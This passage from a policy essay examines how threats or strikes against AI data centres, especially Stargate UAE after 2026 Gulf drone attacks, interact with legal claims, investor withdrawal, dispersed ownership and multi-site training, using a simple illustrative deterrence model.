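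The evidence for a wider move to India is weaker. Atalan writes that Indian operators received enquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks, and that AWS and Microsoft were exploring ways to redirect work from Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Oman to India and Singapore. Five hundred megawatts is half of Stargate UAE's first phase, but enquiries don't commit customers to a contract, and worried customers may send the same enquiry to several operators.

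Amazon is staying in the Gulf. It says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure and will report on progress in the coming months. It also plans a $6 billion data centre campus in Louisiana, but this is poor evidence that it is leaving the Gulf, because it had already announced $12 billion of investment in that state in February, before the war. There is better evidence of renewed confidence in the region. ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced a partnership on 2 November 2026, eight months after the first strikes, and building work continues at Stargate UAE. The largest Gulf investment figures do not show renewed confidence, because they predate the war. Microsoft's $15.2 billion plan for the Emirates and a $20 billion joint venture between Qatar's state-backed Qai and the Canadian investor Brookfield both date from 2025.

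Commentators expected somewhat more disruption. Atalan forecast delays, higher insurance costs and some stalled megaprojects. Abuwasel thought companies would pay to keep copies of their systems in several regions, which would raise cloud providers' revenue. Both forecasts are plausible, but AWS's growth since March does not confirm Abuwasel's, because demand for AI was already driving that growth.

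Most Gulf data-centre operators could not follow their customers abroad. According to Világgazdaság, the research firm DC Byte counts about 230 data centres completed or under development in six Arab countries, and an American technology giant, usually Amazon, runs only a few of them entirely on its own. Others belong to local companies that rent space to foreign ones. If the tenants leave when their contracts allow, the local companies still own the buildings and owe the debt.

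### Suing the state that attacked

An owner might hope to recover its loss from the attacker. The best-known American case is *Argentine Republic v. Amerada Hess Shipping Corp.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1989. It arose from the Falklands War. On 3 June 1982 the US Maritime Administration sent Britain and Argentina a list of neutral ships with American connections that would be crossing the South Atlantic, so that neither country would attack them. The list included the *Hercules*, a Liberian oil tanker, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Amerada Hess Shipping Corporation and United Carriers Inc. v. Argentine Republic*. Five days later Argentine aircraft bombed the tanker in international waters. An unexploded bomb lodged in the hull, and the owner had the ship sunk because removing it was too dangerous.

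The owner and the company that had chartered the ship claimed about $12 million. They could not find an Argentine lawyer willing to take the case, so they sued in New York. An appeals court let the suit proceed in 1987 on the ground that attacking a neutral ship violated international law. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 is the only basis for suing a foreign state in American courts and that none of the Act's exceptions applied. The exception for wrongful damage covers only damage inside the United States.

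An owner of chips in Abu Dhabi would meet the same obstacle if it sued China in New York. Showing that China knew whose property it was attacking would not help, since Argentina had received the list and the suit against it still failed. An owner of chips in Texas would at least have an argument under the exception for damage on American soil, so moving a site to the United States improves its owner's legal position as well as its defences. Congress has since allowed some suits against states that Washington designates as sponsors of terrorism, including Iran, but that exception centres on deaths and injuries and would be hard to use if nobody in the building was hurt. China is not a designated state.

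International claims have a mixed record. During the Spanish-American War in 1898, the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables. An arbitration tribunal rejected the company's claim in 1923, ruling that cutting the cables was a legitimate act of war. Abuwasel concludes that claims over the 2026 strikes are very unlikely to succeed. However, the telegraph company's contract obliged it to carry Spanish government messages, whereas nobody has shown that the Amazon buildings served any army. The precedent also would not excuse the strikes if they were unlawful.

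The larger problem is making the attacker pay. After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council set up a commission that awarded about $52 billion to governments, companies and individuals, paid from Iraq's oil revenue. This was possible because Iraq had lost and no permanent member of the Council protected it. China is a permanent member and could veto a similar commission.

### Claims against the host state

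Investment treaties give foreign owners a claim against the host state, which may itself be a victim of the attack. Many of these treaties promise foreign investors "full protection and security". Arbitrators generally read this as a duty to take reasonable care, not as a guarantee. *AAPL v. Sri Lanka*, the first arbitration brought under such a treaty, concerned a shrimp farm destroyed during a government operation against rebels. In 1990 the tribunal held Sri Lanka liable for not taking sensible precautions and awarded the British investor $460,000 of the roughly $8 million it had claimed.

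A government that intercepted more than 90% of incoming drones and missiles could probably show reasonable care. Its position would be weaker if it had received a specific threat against one site and done nothing to protect it. Treaties often contain a clause on war losses, but many of these clauses only require the host government to treat foreign owners no worse than its own citizens if it compensates anyone.

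The United States has had an investment treaty with Bahrain since 2001 but has none with the Emirates, where the drones did the most damage on 1 March. An American company in Abu Dhabi would therefore have to rely on its contracts or on a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the Emirates.

The same treaties can make a host less willing to give in to a threat. If the host closed a foreign company's data centre because a rival power demanded it, the owner could claim that the host had in effect seized its investment. The owner would probably bring such a claim, and might bring a different one if the host left the site open and failed to protect it.

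### Whether private flight helps the threatening state

How much a threatening state gains when customers leave depends on what it wants. Iran wanted American companies out of the Gulf, so every departing customer brought it closer to that aim. A state that wants to stop a training run gains much less, because the developer can continue the run elsewhere.

If China threatened to strike Stargate UAE over frontier training there, insurers would charge for the danger to the whole site, whatever the chips were computing. Local banks and ministries would find it hard to leave because of data rules and the need for fast connections. OpenAI could move a training run much more easily, since training does not have to be near users. The threat would therefore tend to drive out training and leave ordinary services, which would satisfy China if it had demanded only that the site not train frontier models.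 But OpenAI would probably continue the run in Texas or another American state, where China could not strike it without attacking American territory.

Computing work could also move to a country that is even harder to threaten. India, where some Gulf customers have been looking for space, has nuclear weapons and is a rival of China. Neither Beijing nor a coalition enforcing a ban on frontier AI could bomb an Indian data centre without risking nuclear war.

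Moving would still take time because spare computing is scarce, and the threatening state might value the delay. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July that the company would not be able to meet all its demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027, despite planning $220 billion of capital spending this year. A developer that suddenly needed a gigawatt would have to take capacity from its own users or pay other customers to give theirs up. A delay of several months could matter a great deal in a close race. The delay would matter less if the threat came while the site was still empty, because the developer could order its next chips for another site.

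A coalition that had banned frontier training in all its member countries would benefit most from private firms withdrawing from threatened sites. If insurers and lenders abandoned a data centre in a weak neutral state, its owner could not lawfully resume the training run in any member country and would have few other countries to move it to. The coalition could also ask its own insurers and banks to withdraw, which would put pressure on the site without any threat of force.

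### Gulf money in American AI developers

Gulf state funds own parts of the companies that rent computing in their countries. MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It was one of the lead investors in Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and the Qatar Investment Authority also took part. In 2024, an affiliate of the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala agreed to buy about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX acquired the company, and Humain's stake became SpaceX shares.

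The funds' percentage stakes are mostly not public, and the sums they originally paid are a poor guide to what the stakes are worth now. Investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion when the FTX shares were sold and at $380 billion in February 2026. If Mubadala's affiliate has kept its shares, they are probably worth several billion dollars. Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and convertible notes at about $74 billion at the end of March 2026, after recording gains of almost $17 billion on them in the quarter when drones hit its data centres.

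These holdings reduce what a host state loses when a private company moves its computing elsewhere. If OpenAI moved a training run from Abu Dhabi to Texas, the Emirates would lose rent and influence, but MGX would still share in any profit from the finished model. An Emirati government under pressure from China might therefore be more willing to let the training leave quietly than its stake in the buildings alone would suggest. It would still have to fill an expensive site and pay higher insurance premiums until the threat eased.

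## Whether dispersed ownership makes a threat less believable

Companies from several countries own, operate, finance or supply Stargate UAE. One might expect this to protect it, on the following argument:

1. A strike on the site would harm nationals of several states.
2. Those states would make the attacker pay for it.
3. The attacker foresees this.
4. The addressee knows that the attacker foresees it.
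5. The addressee therefore does not believe the threat.

The conclusion depends on every step of the argument. The weakest step is the claim that the owners' governments would punish the attacker, because dispersed ownership also gives each government less reason to do so.

### How much each state would lose

A strike on Stargate UAE would certainly cost Emirati, American and Japanese companies money, but dispersed ownership makes each loss smaller. If five companies from five countries owned equal shares of a $30 billion site, destroying it would cost each of them $6 billion. That is less than Amazon spends on capital projects in two weeks, and governments rarely risk war over losses of that size.

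Deaths would matter far more politically than property damage. But a data centre employs few people once it is running, and a warning gives their employer time to evacuate them. A strike that follows a threat may therefore destroy a lot of property without killing anyone, which makes it easier for the owners' governments to respond only with a protest.

### Foreign owners as a tripwire

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1960s why a small foreign force, which strategists call a tripwire, can protect a place it could not defend. The American garrison in West Berlin would have lost to a Soviet attack, but the deaths of its soldiers would have forced the president to enter the war. Foreign owners of a computing site might have a similar effect, since any attack on the site would also harm them.

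A government stations soldiers abroad to show that it will fight, and their deaths would make it very hard to back down. A company picks a data centre site for its cheap energy and quick permits, and if the site is destroyed, its home government can say that the company knew the risk. A closer comparison for dispersed ownership would be the multinational battlegroups that NATO has kept in Poland and the Baltic states since 2017. But the countries in those battlegroups had promised to defend one another before they sent troops, while the co-owners of a data centre may come from countries that have made no such promise.

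*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that private ownership leaves the American position ambiguous, because the government has not clearly committed to protecting companies' AI systems or punishing attacks on them. A rival could reasonably conclude that sabotage carries an acceptable risk. The agenda draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, who put a national AI deterrence strategy among the ten most important tasks. It recommends a detailed internal policy, mostly classified, and a short public statement that leaves the exact response open. Such a statement would help American owners more than their partners, and it might leave unclear whether chips that G42 owns and OpenAI uses are American.

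When the owners come from several countries, each government also has an incentive to let the others act. Each would bear the full cost of its own sanctions on China, while all of them would benefit if China became more cautious. Allies with a common headquarters and a habit of joint sanctions can overcome this problem, but states whose investors happen to share a data center probably cannot.

### Evidence from foreign-owned mines

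The closest test of whether an owner's nationality protects a site comes from mining. *The Restraining Effects of Foreign Direct Investment on Armed Conflict* (Shim, 2024) uses data on 6,222 mining facilities in 148 countries between 1998 and 2010. It compares the change in the number of armed conflicts after foreign miners arrived with the change in similar areas, looking mainly at conflicts within 300 kilometres of a mine.

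Mines whose owners came from countries spending more than $50 billion a year on their armed forces had about two fewer conflicts nearby. The effect shrank by roughly 0.03 conflicts for every $1 billion less the home state spent. Shim also compared nine home states individually. American, French, Italian and Russian ownership had a clear effect, while Canadian, Chinese, Japanese, German and British ownership did not. He attributes the difference to military strength and a reputation for intervening. Richer companies, which could more easily bribe armed groups or hire guards, did not have noticeably more or less conflict near their mines. The full study, *Armed Conflict and the Location of Extractive Foreign Direct Investment* (2025), also concludes that conflict fell after foreign miners arrived, and fell further when their home state spent more on its military.

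Some of the brief's examples are less convincing than its statistics. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Shim maps much less violence near foreign-owned mines after 2003 than before, but the Second Congo War also ended that year. In the Donbas region of Ukraine, separatists attacked Ukrainian mines in 2014 and spared one belonging to the German company Knauf. He attributes this to the military reputation of Germany and NATO, although German ownership had no clear effect in his figures. Knauf closed the site on the day Russia invaded in 2022, so whatever restrained the separatists did not make the site safe to operate during an attack by a state.

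The attackers in this research were mostly armed groups, which a foreign army could hope to defeat. A Chinese government deciding whether to strike a data centre would have much less to fear from French special forces, so the findings may not apply as well to states. The results still suggest that the nationality of the owners matters more than the number of nationalities. If so, American participation in Stargate UAE would provide most of the deterrence, and SoftBank's Japanese money would add little. Chinese ownership would give a data centre in Malaysia little protection, though the data end in 2010, seven years before China opened its first overseas military base, in Djibouti.

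### What the attacker and the addressee know

Ownership can deter only an attacker that knows about it. The United States apparently did not know who owned the Al-Shifa factory until after destroying it. Data centres can be harder to trace than factories, because one company may own the building, another the chips and a third the lease, while investors hold their shares through funds. An owner that wants its nationality to deter attacks should therefore publicise it. But publicity can also attract attacks if the attacker is already at war with the owner's home state, as Iran's company lists illustrate.

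The recipient of the threat has to estimate how much the attacker wants to stop the training run and how much retaliation the attacker expects. It may conclude that a strike is unlikely and still give in. If the Emirati government thought there was a 30% chance of losing a $30 billion site, the expected loss would be $9 billion, and keeping one training run out of the country might cost much less. Credibility is a matter of degree, so even if a strike would harm the attacker, the recipient may not dismiss the threat entirely.

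Delaney makes the related point that vague threats can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably behave more aggressively if it knew that nobody ever would. He also sees reason to doubt Beijing in particular, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

### A model of the attacker's decision

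A simple model makes it easier to see when an additional owner helps. Suppose that the attacker strikes if

V × s > C + the sum of p × L over all the states that might retaliate.

V is the value to the attacker of stopping the run, and s is the chance that the strike stops it. C is the attacker's direct loss from the strike, such as the weapons it uses and the damage to its reputation. For each state that might retaliate, p is the chance that it does and L is the loss it would then inflict. The left side is the attacker's expected gain, and the right side is its expected loss.

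The numbers below are invented. V is 100 and C is 20 in every case. The last column converts the result into a rough measure of credibility, assuming the addressee knows everything except V and thinks V is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200.

| Case | Expected gain | Expected cost | Strike? | Chance of a strike, as the addressee sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner state (p = 0.5, L = 80), s = 0.5 | 50 | 20 + 40 = 60 | No | 40% |
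| Five weakly committed states (p = 0.05, L = 40 each), s = 0.5 | 50 | 20 + 10 = 30 | Yes | 70% |
| Five firmly allied states (p = 0.5, L = 20 each), s = 0.5 | 50 | 20 + 50 = 70 | No | 30% |
| Five weakly committed states and dispersed siting, s = 0.2 | 20 | 20 + 10 = 30 | No | 25% |

If one committed owner sells to five uncommitted ones, the site becomes easier to threaten. Together the five could inflict a loss of 200, far more than the single owner's 80, but the attacker does not expect them to. For the strike to stop being worthwhile, each would need a 15% chance of retaliating, rather than the assumed 5%. Alternatively, the site would need at least fifteen such owners, since each adds only 2 to the attacker's expected loss.

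Firm allies protect the site better than the single owner, even though each ally would inflict only a quarter of the damage. If the five allies decide independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one retaliates, compared with 23% for the five weakly committed states. If the allies always act together, there is a 50% chance that none retaliates, but the expected damage to the attacker is still 70 because otherwise all five retaliate. An attacker that mainly feared the worst outcome would be more afraid of allies that act together.

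The table leaves out the guarantor, which at Stargate UAE probably matters more than all the minor owners together. Adding a guarantor with p = 0.5 and L = 80 to the five weakly committed states raises the expected cost from 30 to 70, so there is no strike. Bringing in more foreign owners does not weaken deterrence as long as the guarantor's commitment stays the same. But Washington might care less about a site in which American companies held only a fifth. If its chance of retaliating fell to 0.2, the expected cost would fall to 46 and the strike would go ahead. In this example, the guarantor's chance of retaliating must be at least 0.25 to prevent the strike.

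Location enters the model in the same way. American retaliation would be much more likely and more severe after a strike on American soil than after one on Abu Dhabi. A run in the Gulf with owners from six countries could therefore be in more danger than the same run in Texas with one American owner. In that case, the added danger would come from the location, and dispersed ownership would not make up for it.

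A large enough V can also outweigh every other factor. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a rival's superintelligence could threaten China's survival. If that raised V to 1,000, the expected gain would be 500 with a single site and 200 with dispersed siting, and the attacker would strike in all four cases. People who disagree about whether shared ownership would protect a data centre may therefore be disagreeing about how frightened Chinese leaders would be.

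The model also leaves out the penalty for bluffing. A government that threatens publicly and then does nothing may lose credibility on other matters, including Taiwan. If backing down carried a penalty of 15, the attacker would strike in the first case after all, because the comparison would then be between 65 and 60. Making a threat publicly can therefore make it more believable. China's unfulfilled warnings suggest that this penalty may be low for Beijing, at least when few people expected it to act.

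Leaders may not reason like this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, leaves open whether they would order aggressive sabotage. It notes that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation in current relations between the United States and China, and that most known sabotage between states happened in wartime. It also lists precedents for sabotaging private companies as a subject for research. There is therefore no reliable value for p, L or V, and the model is useful only for seeing how a change in one of them affects the result.

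### Investment and war between states

Political scientists have long studied whether countries with economic ties fight less. Most of this work concerns trade, but *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) also covers investment and currency arrangements. It examines pairs of states from 1951 to 1985 that were neighbours or included a major power, and records every year in which a pair began a militarised dispute, meaning that one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other. It controls for trade, democracy, growth, alliances, distance and the balance of power.

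For a typical pair of neighbours without an alliance, the chance of a new dispute was 1.05% a year. It was 0.28% if both foreign direct investment and openness to capital were one standard deviation higher, and 0.13% if the two states also traded more and tied their currencies to the same anchor. The investment figures cover only about 2,200 pair-years, a tenth of the full sample, and they measure each state's total foreign investment rather than what the two had invested in each other. The result suggests that states deeply involved in world capital markets fight less, but it does not show that China would avoid bombing a building because a particular country's investors owned part of it.

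Later studies partly support the finding. Bussmann's *Foreign direct investment and militarized international conflict* (2010) found that between 1980 and 2000, countries with more foreign investment were less likely to enter disputes in which people died. Such disputes also drove investment away, but the result held after accounting for this reverse effect. Lee and Mitchell's *Foreign Direct Investment and Territorial Disputes* (2012) measured investment between the two rivals themselves. It found that this investment made no difference to whether a state raised a new territorial claim, but made serious violence over existing claims less likely. If the same holds for data centres, mutual investment might not prevent a quarrel over a training run but could help keep it from escalating to strikes.

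Ito (2025) points out in *Trade and War, Revisited* that the number of militarised disputes has not fallen since the Second World War, even though trade and investment ties have deepened. But there are many more states now than in 1945, so the total is not strong evidence against the idea that such ties discourage conflict.

### Why shared losses might not reduce the danger

Gartzke and colleagues reject the usual explanation of their result, that states avoid war because they would lose money. They illustrate the problem with two states, A and B, that are dividing $100 and each have an even chance of winning it all by fighting. A knows only that B's costs of fighting are between $0 and $40. A's best offer to B is $30, which B rejects if its costs are below $20.

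Now suppose that both states also earn $10 from economic ties that a war would destroy. B has more to lose, so it would accept $10 less. But A knows this and lowers its offer to $20. B still rejects the offer if its costs are below $20, so war is just as likely.

The same could happen with a shared data centre. If Chinese leaders became more reluctant to strike a site because Japanese, European and Emirati companies owned parts of it, Washington could notice and let OpenAI attempt a more ambitious training run there. The risk of a strike might then be as high as it would have been without the foreign owners, with a more dangerous model in training. This depends on Washington judging China's reluctance correctly and being willing to take advantage of it. A developer that only wanted to run its business might not push that far.

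Gartzke and colleagues think that economic ties reduce conflict mainly by giving governments a way to show they are serious without using force. During the Suez crisis, the United States began selling pounds on 5 November 1956 to make Britain end its attack on Egypt, and told Britain that the sales would continue. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day. In 1911 France and Britain withdrew money from German banks during a dispute over Morocco, and Germany conceded that November. Hurting a shared economic interest shows that a government is serious in a way that a diplomatic protest does not, because a government that was bluffing would be less willing to accept its own losses.

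Lee and Mitchell disagree about the mechanism. They found that investment had a stronger calming effect between states that had already used or threatened force over the same issue, and they take this as evidence that the prospect of economic loss matters. If the prospect of loss deters attack, a host country should attract as many exposed owners as possible. If signalling matters more, it should want China in particular to have a stake, which Beijing could give up as a warning before it considered using missiles.

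### When the threatening state has a stake in the site

A state that owns or uses part of a site would damage its own interests by striking it. The model adds this damage to the attacker's losses. With five weakly committed owner states, the attacker gains 50 and loses 30, so a stake worth 20 to the attacker would be enough to prevent the strike without any other government having to retaliate.

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, comes closest to this arrangement. American, Chinese and other companies have invested heavily in data centres there. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, in an article for the Modern War Institute, write that it is difficult to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly. They expect both Chinese investment and Malaysia's importance as a neighbour and trading partner to restrain Beijing. In a wider war, they expect Beijing to use diplomatic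 pressure or other coercion to deny American companies access to the data centres.

Mixed ownership of a region gives individual sites only limited protection. Chinese and American companies in Johor mostly occupy different buildings, and a precise strike could hit one and leave another standing. Sharing a building would protect them more, but American export rules and both governments' fear of espionage make that unlikely for frontier training. A stake is also easier to withdraw if it is only a lease. A Chinese customer could move its work out in a few weeks, and if everyone understood that this removed a restraint on China, the departure would be a useful warning to the threatened party.

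The Emirates gave up most of this protection when they cut their AI ties with China in return for American chips. If they restored some of those ties, an attack on the Gulf's data centres would cause losses within China, but the Emirates could lose the American support on which the rest of their protection depends. Their funds' shares in American developers do not help here, because they give the Emirates a stake in American success but give China nothing to lose.

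### Spreading a training run over several sites

Having more owners can increase the harm an attacker should expect to suffer from a strike, while having more sites lowers the chance that the strike stops the run. In the last row of the table, the extra sites meant that a strike was no longer worthwhile for the attacker, even though the five states remained just as unlikely to retaliate.

An attacker could respond by hitting every site, but the cost could exceed the benefit. Suppose the run used five sites in the five weakly committed states, and each strike had a direct cost of 20. Hitting all of them would cost 100, plus 10 in expected retaliation, which is more than the 100 that certain success would be worth. The attacker could instead hit only the site in the weakest country and hope that the developer gave up. But if the five sites were equal, the developer would keep four-fifths of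 its computing power, and the remaining work would take about a quarter longer. A run with six months to go would finish about six weeks late, whereas Delaney counts sabotage as successful only if it delays American development by at least six months.

Training across several sites is difficult because connections between cities are slower than those inside a building. Developers can build very fast dedicated links between campuses. They can also let each campus train its own copy of the model for many steps and merge the copies occasionally, which needs much less communication but may make training less efficient. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and software adjusts it according to how well it did, is easier to spread across sites. Many can generate the attempts, much as they would serve users, and send them to a smaller group of chips that updates the model.

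By 2025, large developers were already training some models across more than one data centre. Google said that it had trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 this way, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network linking a new campus in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, so that the two could work on the same training jobs. Prime Intellect, a small American company, has shown that training can also cross borders. In late 2024 it trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents, and in 2025 it used machines from outside contributors to further train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. But the 2024 project never used more than 112 advanced chips at once, whereas a frontier run can use tens of thousands.

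Developers have published little about where they trained their newest models in 2026, so it is hard to say how common multi-site training has become. But the largest site running in November 2026 had about a gigawatt of computing equipment, so any run that needed much more than that would have to use several sites. No developer appears to have announced a frontier run spread over several countries. The multi-site runs they have described could therefore reduce the damage from a strike without involving another government.

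Delaney lists distributed training and hardened underground sites among the reasons attacks might fail to hold back the United States. He counters that computing is still very centralised and relatively easy to destroy, and that dispersing or protecting it would take enough time and money for China to catch up. Both points can be true at different times. A developer that already has fast links between its campuses is well protected now, while one that planned to use a single gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi would need years to build an equivalent elsewhere.

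Dispersal also has drawbacks for the threatening state's rivals and for peace. Barnett and Scher think that a stable system of mutual threats requires each side to be able to see and interrupt what the other is doing. Sites scattered over many countries are harder to watch, particularly if some of the work is briefly training an existing model further, which needs fewer chips. A rival that feared losing its last chance to stop a project might strike before the new sites opened. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments could agree early to track AI chips and to keep data centres out of bunkers and submarines. Some governments would see good reason not to sign such an agreement, because it would make the threat easier to carry out.

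### Doubts about will and doubts about the addressee

The recipient of a threat may ignore it because it doubts the attacker would strike. But a threat can also fail when everybody believes it, if the recipient cannot do what it demands. To work, a threat needs a recipient that understands it has to act, can comply in time and trusts that complying will spare the site. Adding owners or sites can affect whether the recipient can comply in time, even if the attacker's resolve is unchanged.

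Suppose China threatens a data centre whose five owners must all agree before it evicts a tenant. All five fully believe the threat. Four want to stop the training run, but the fifth has invested in the developer and refuses. China could move missiles closer or cut trade with all five owners' countries, but neither would let the four act alone. China would do better to address the company that runs the machines, the developer's home state or the host government, any of which might be able to stop the work without the owners' consent. It could also give the owners more time to agree.

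Dispersed ownership does not always make a threat less believable, because control of the machines is usually less dispersed than ownership. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI could halt its own job within minutes, no matter how many funds held shares in the buildings. Dispersed sites are a much bigger problem when the threat is addressed to host governments. If a run used five equal sites in five countries, a host that shut its site would slow the run but not stop it, and the host would lose its tenant and annoy Washington. All five hosts would have to comply to end the run, and each might wait for the others. The developer or its home state could still stop the whole run with one order, so a threatener would have little reason to address anybody else.

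An attacker that thinks nobody can comply has no reason to issue a warning, so it must choose between accepting the run and striking without notice. Nothing in the model would prevent it from striking. With five weakly committed owner states and a single site, the expected gain is 50 and the expected cost is 30, whether or not the attacker has made a demand. Owners who made their consortium slow and hard to coerce, hoping to make threats pointless, could therefore be attacked without warning.
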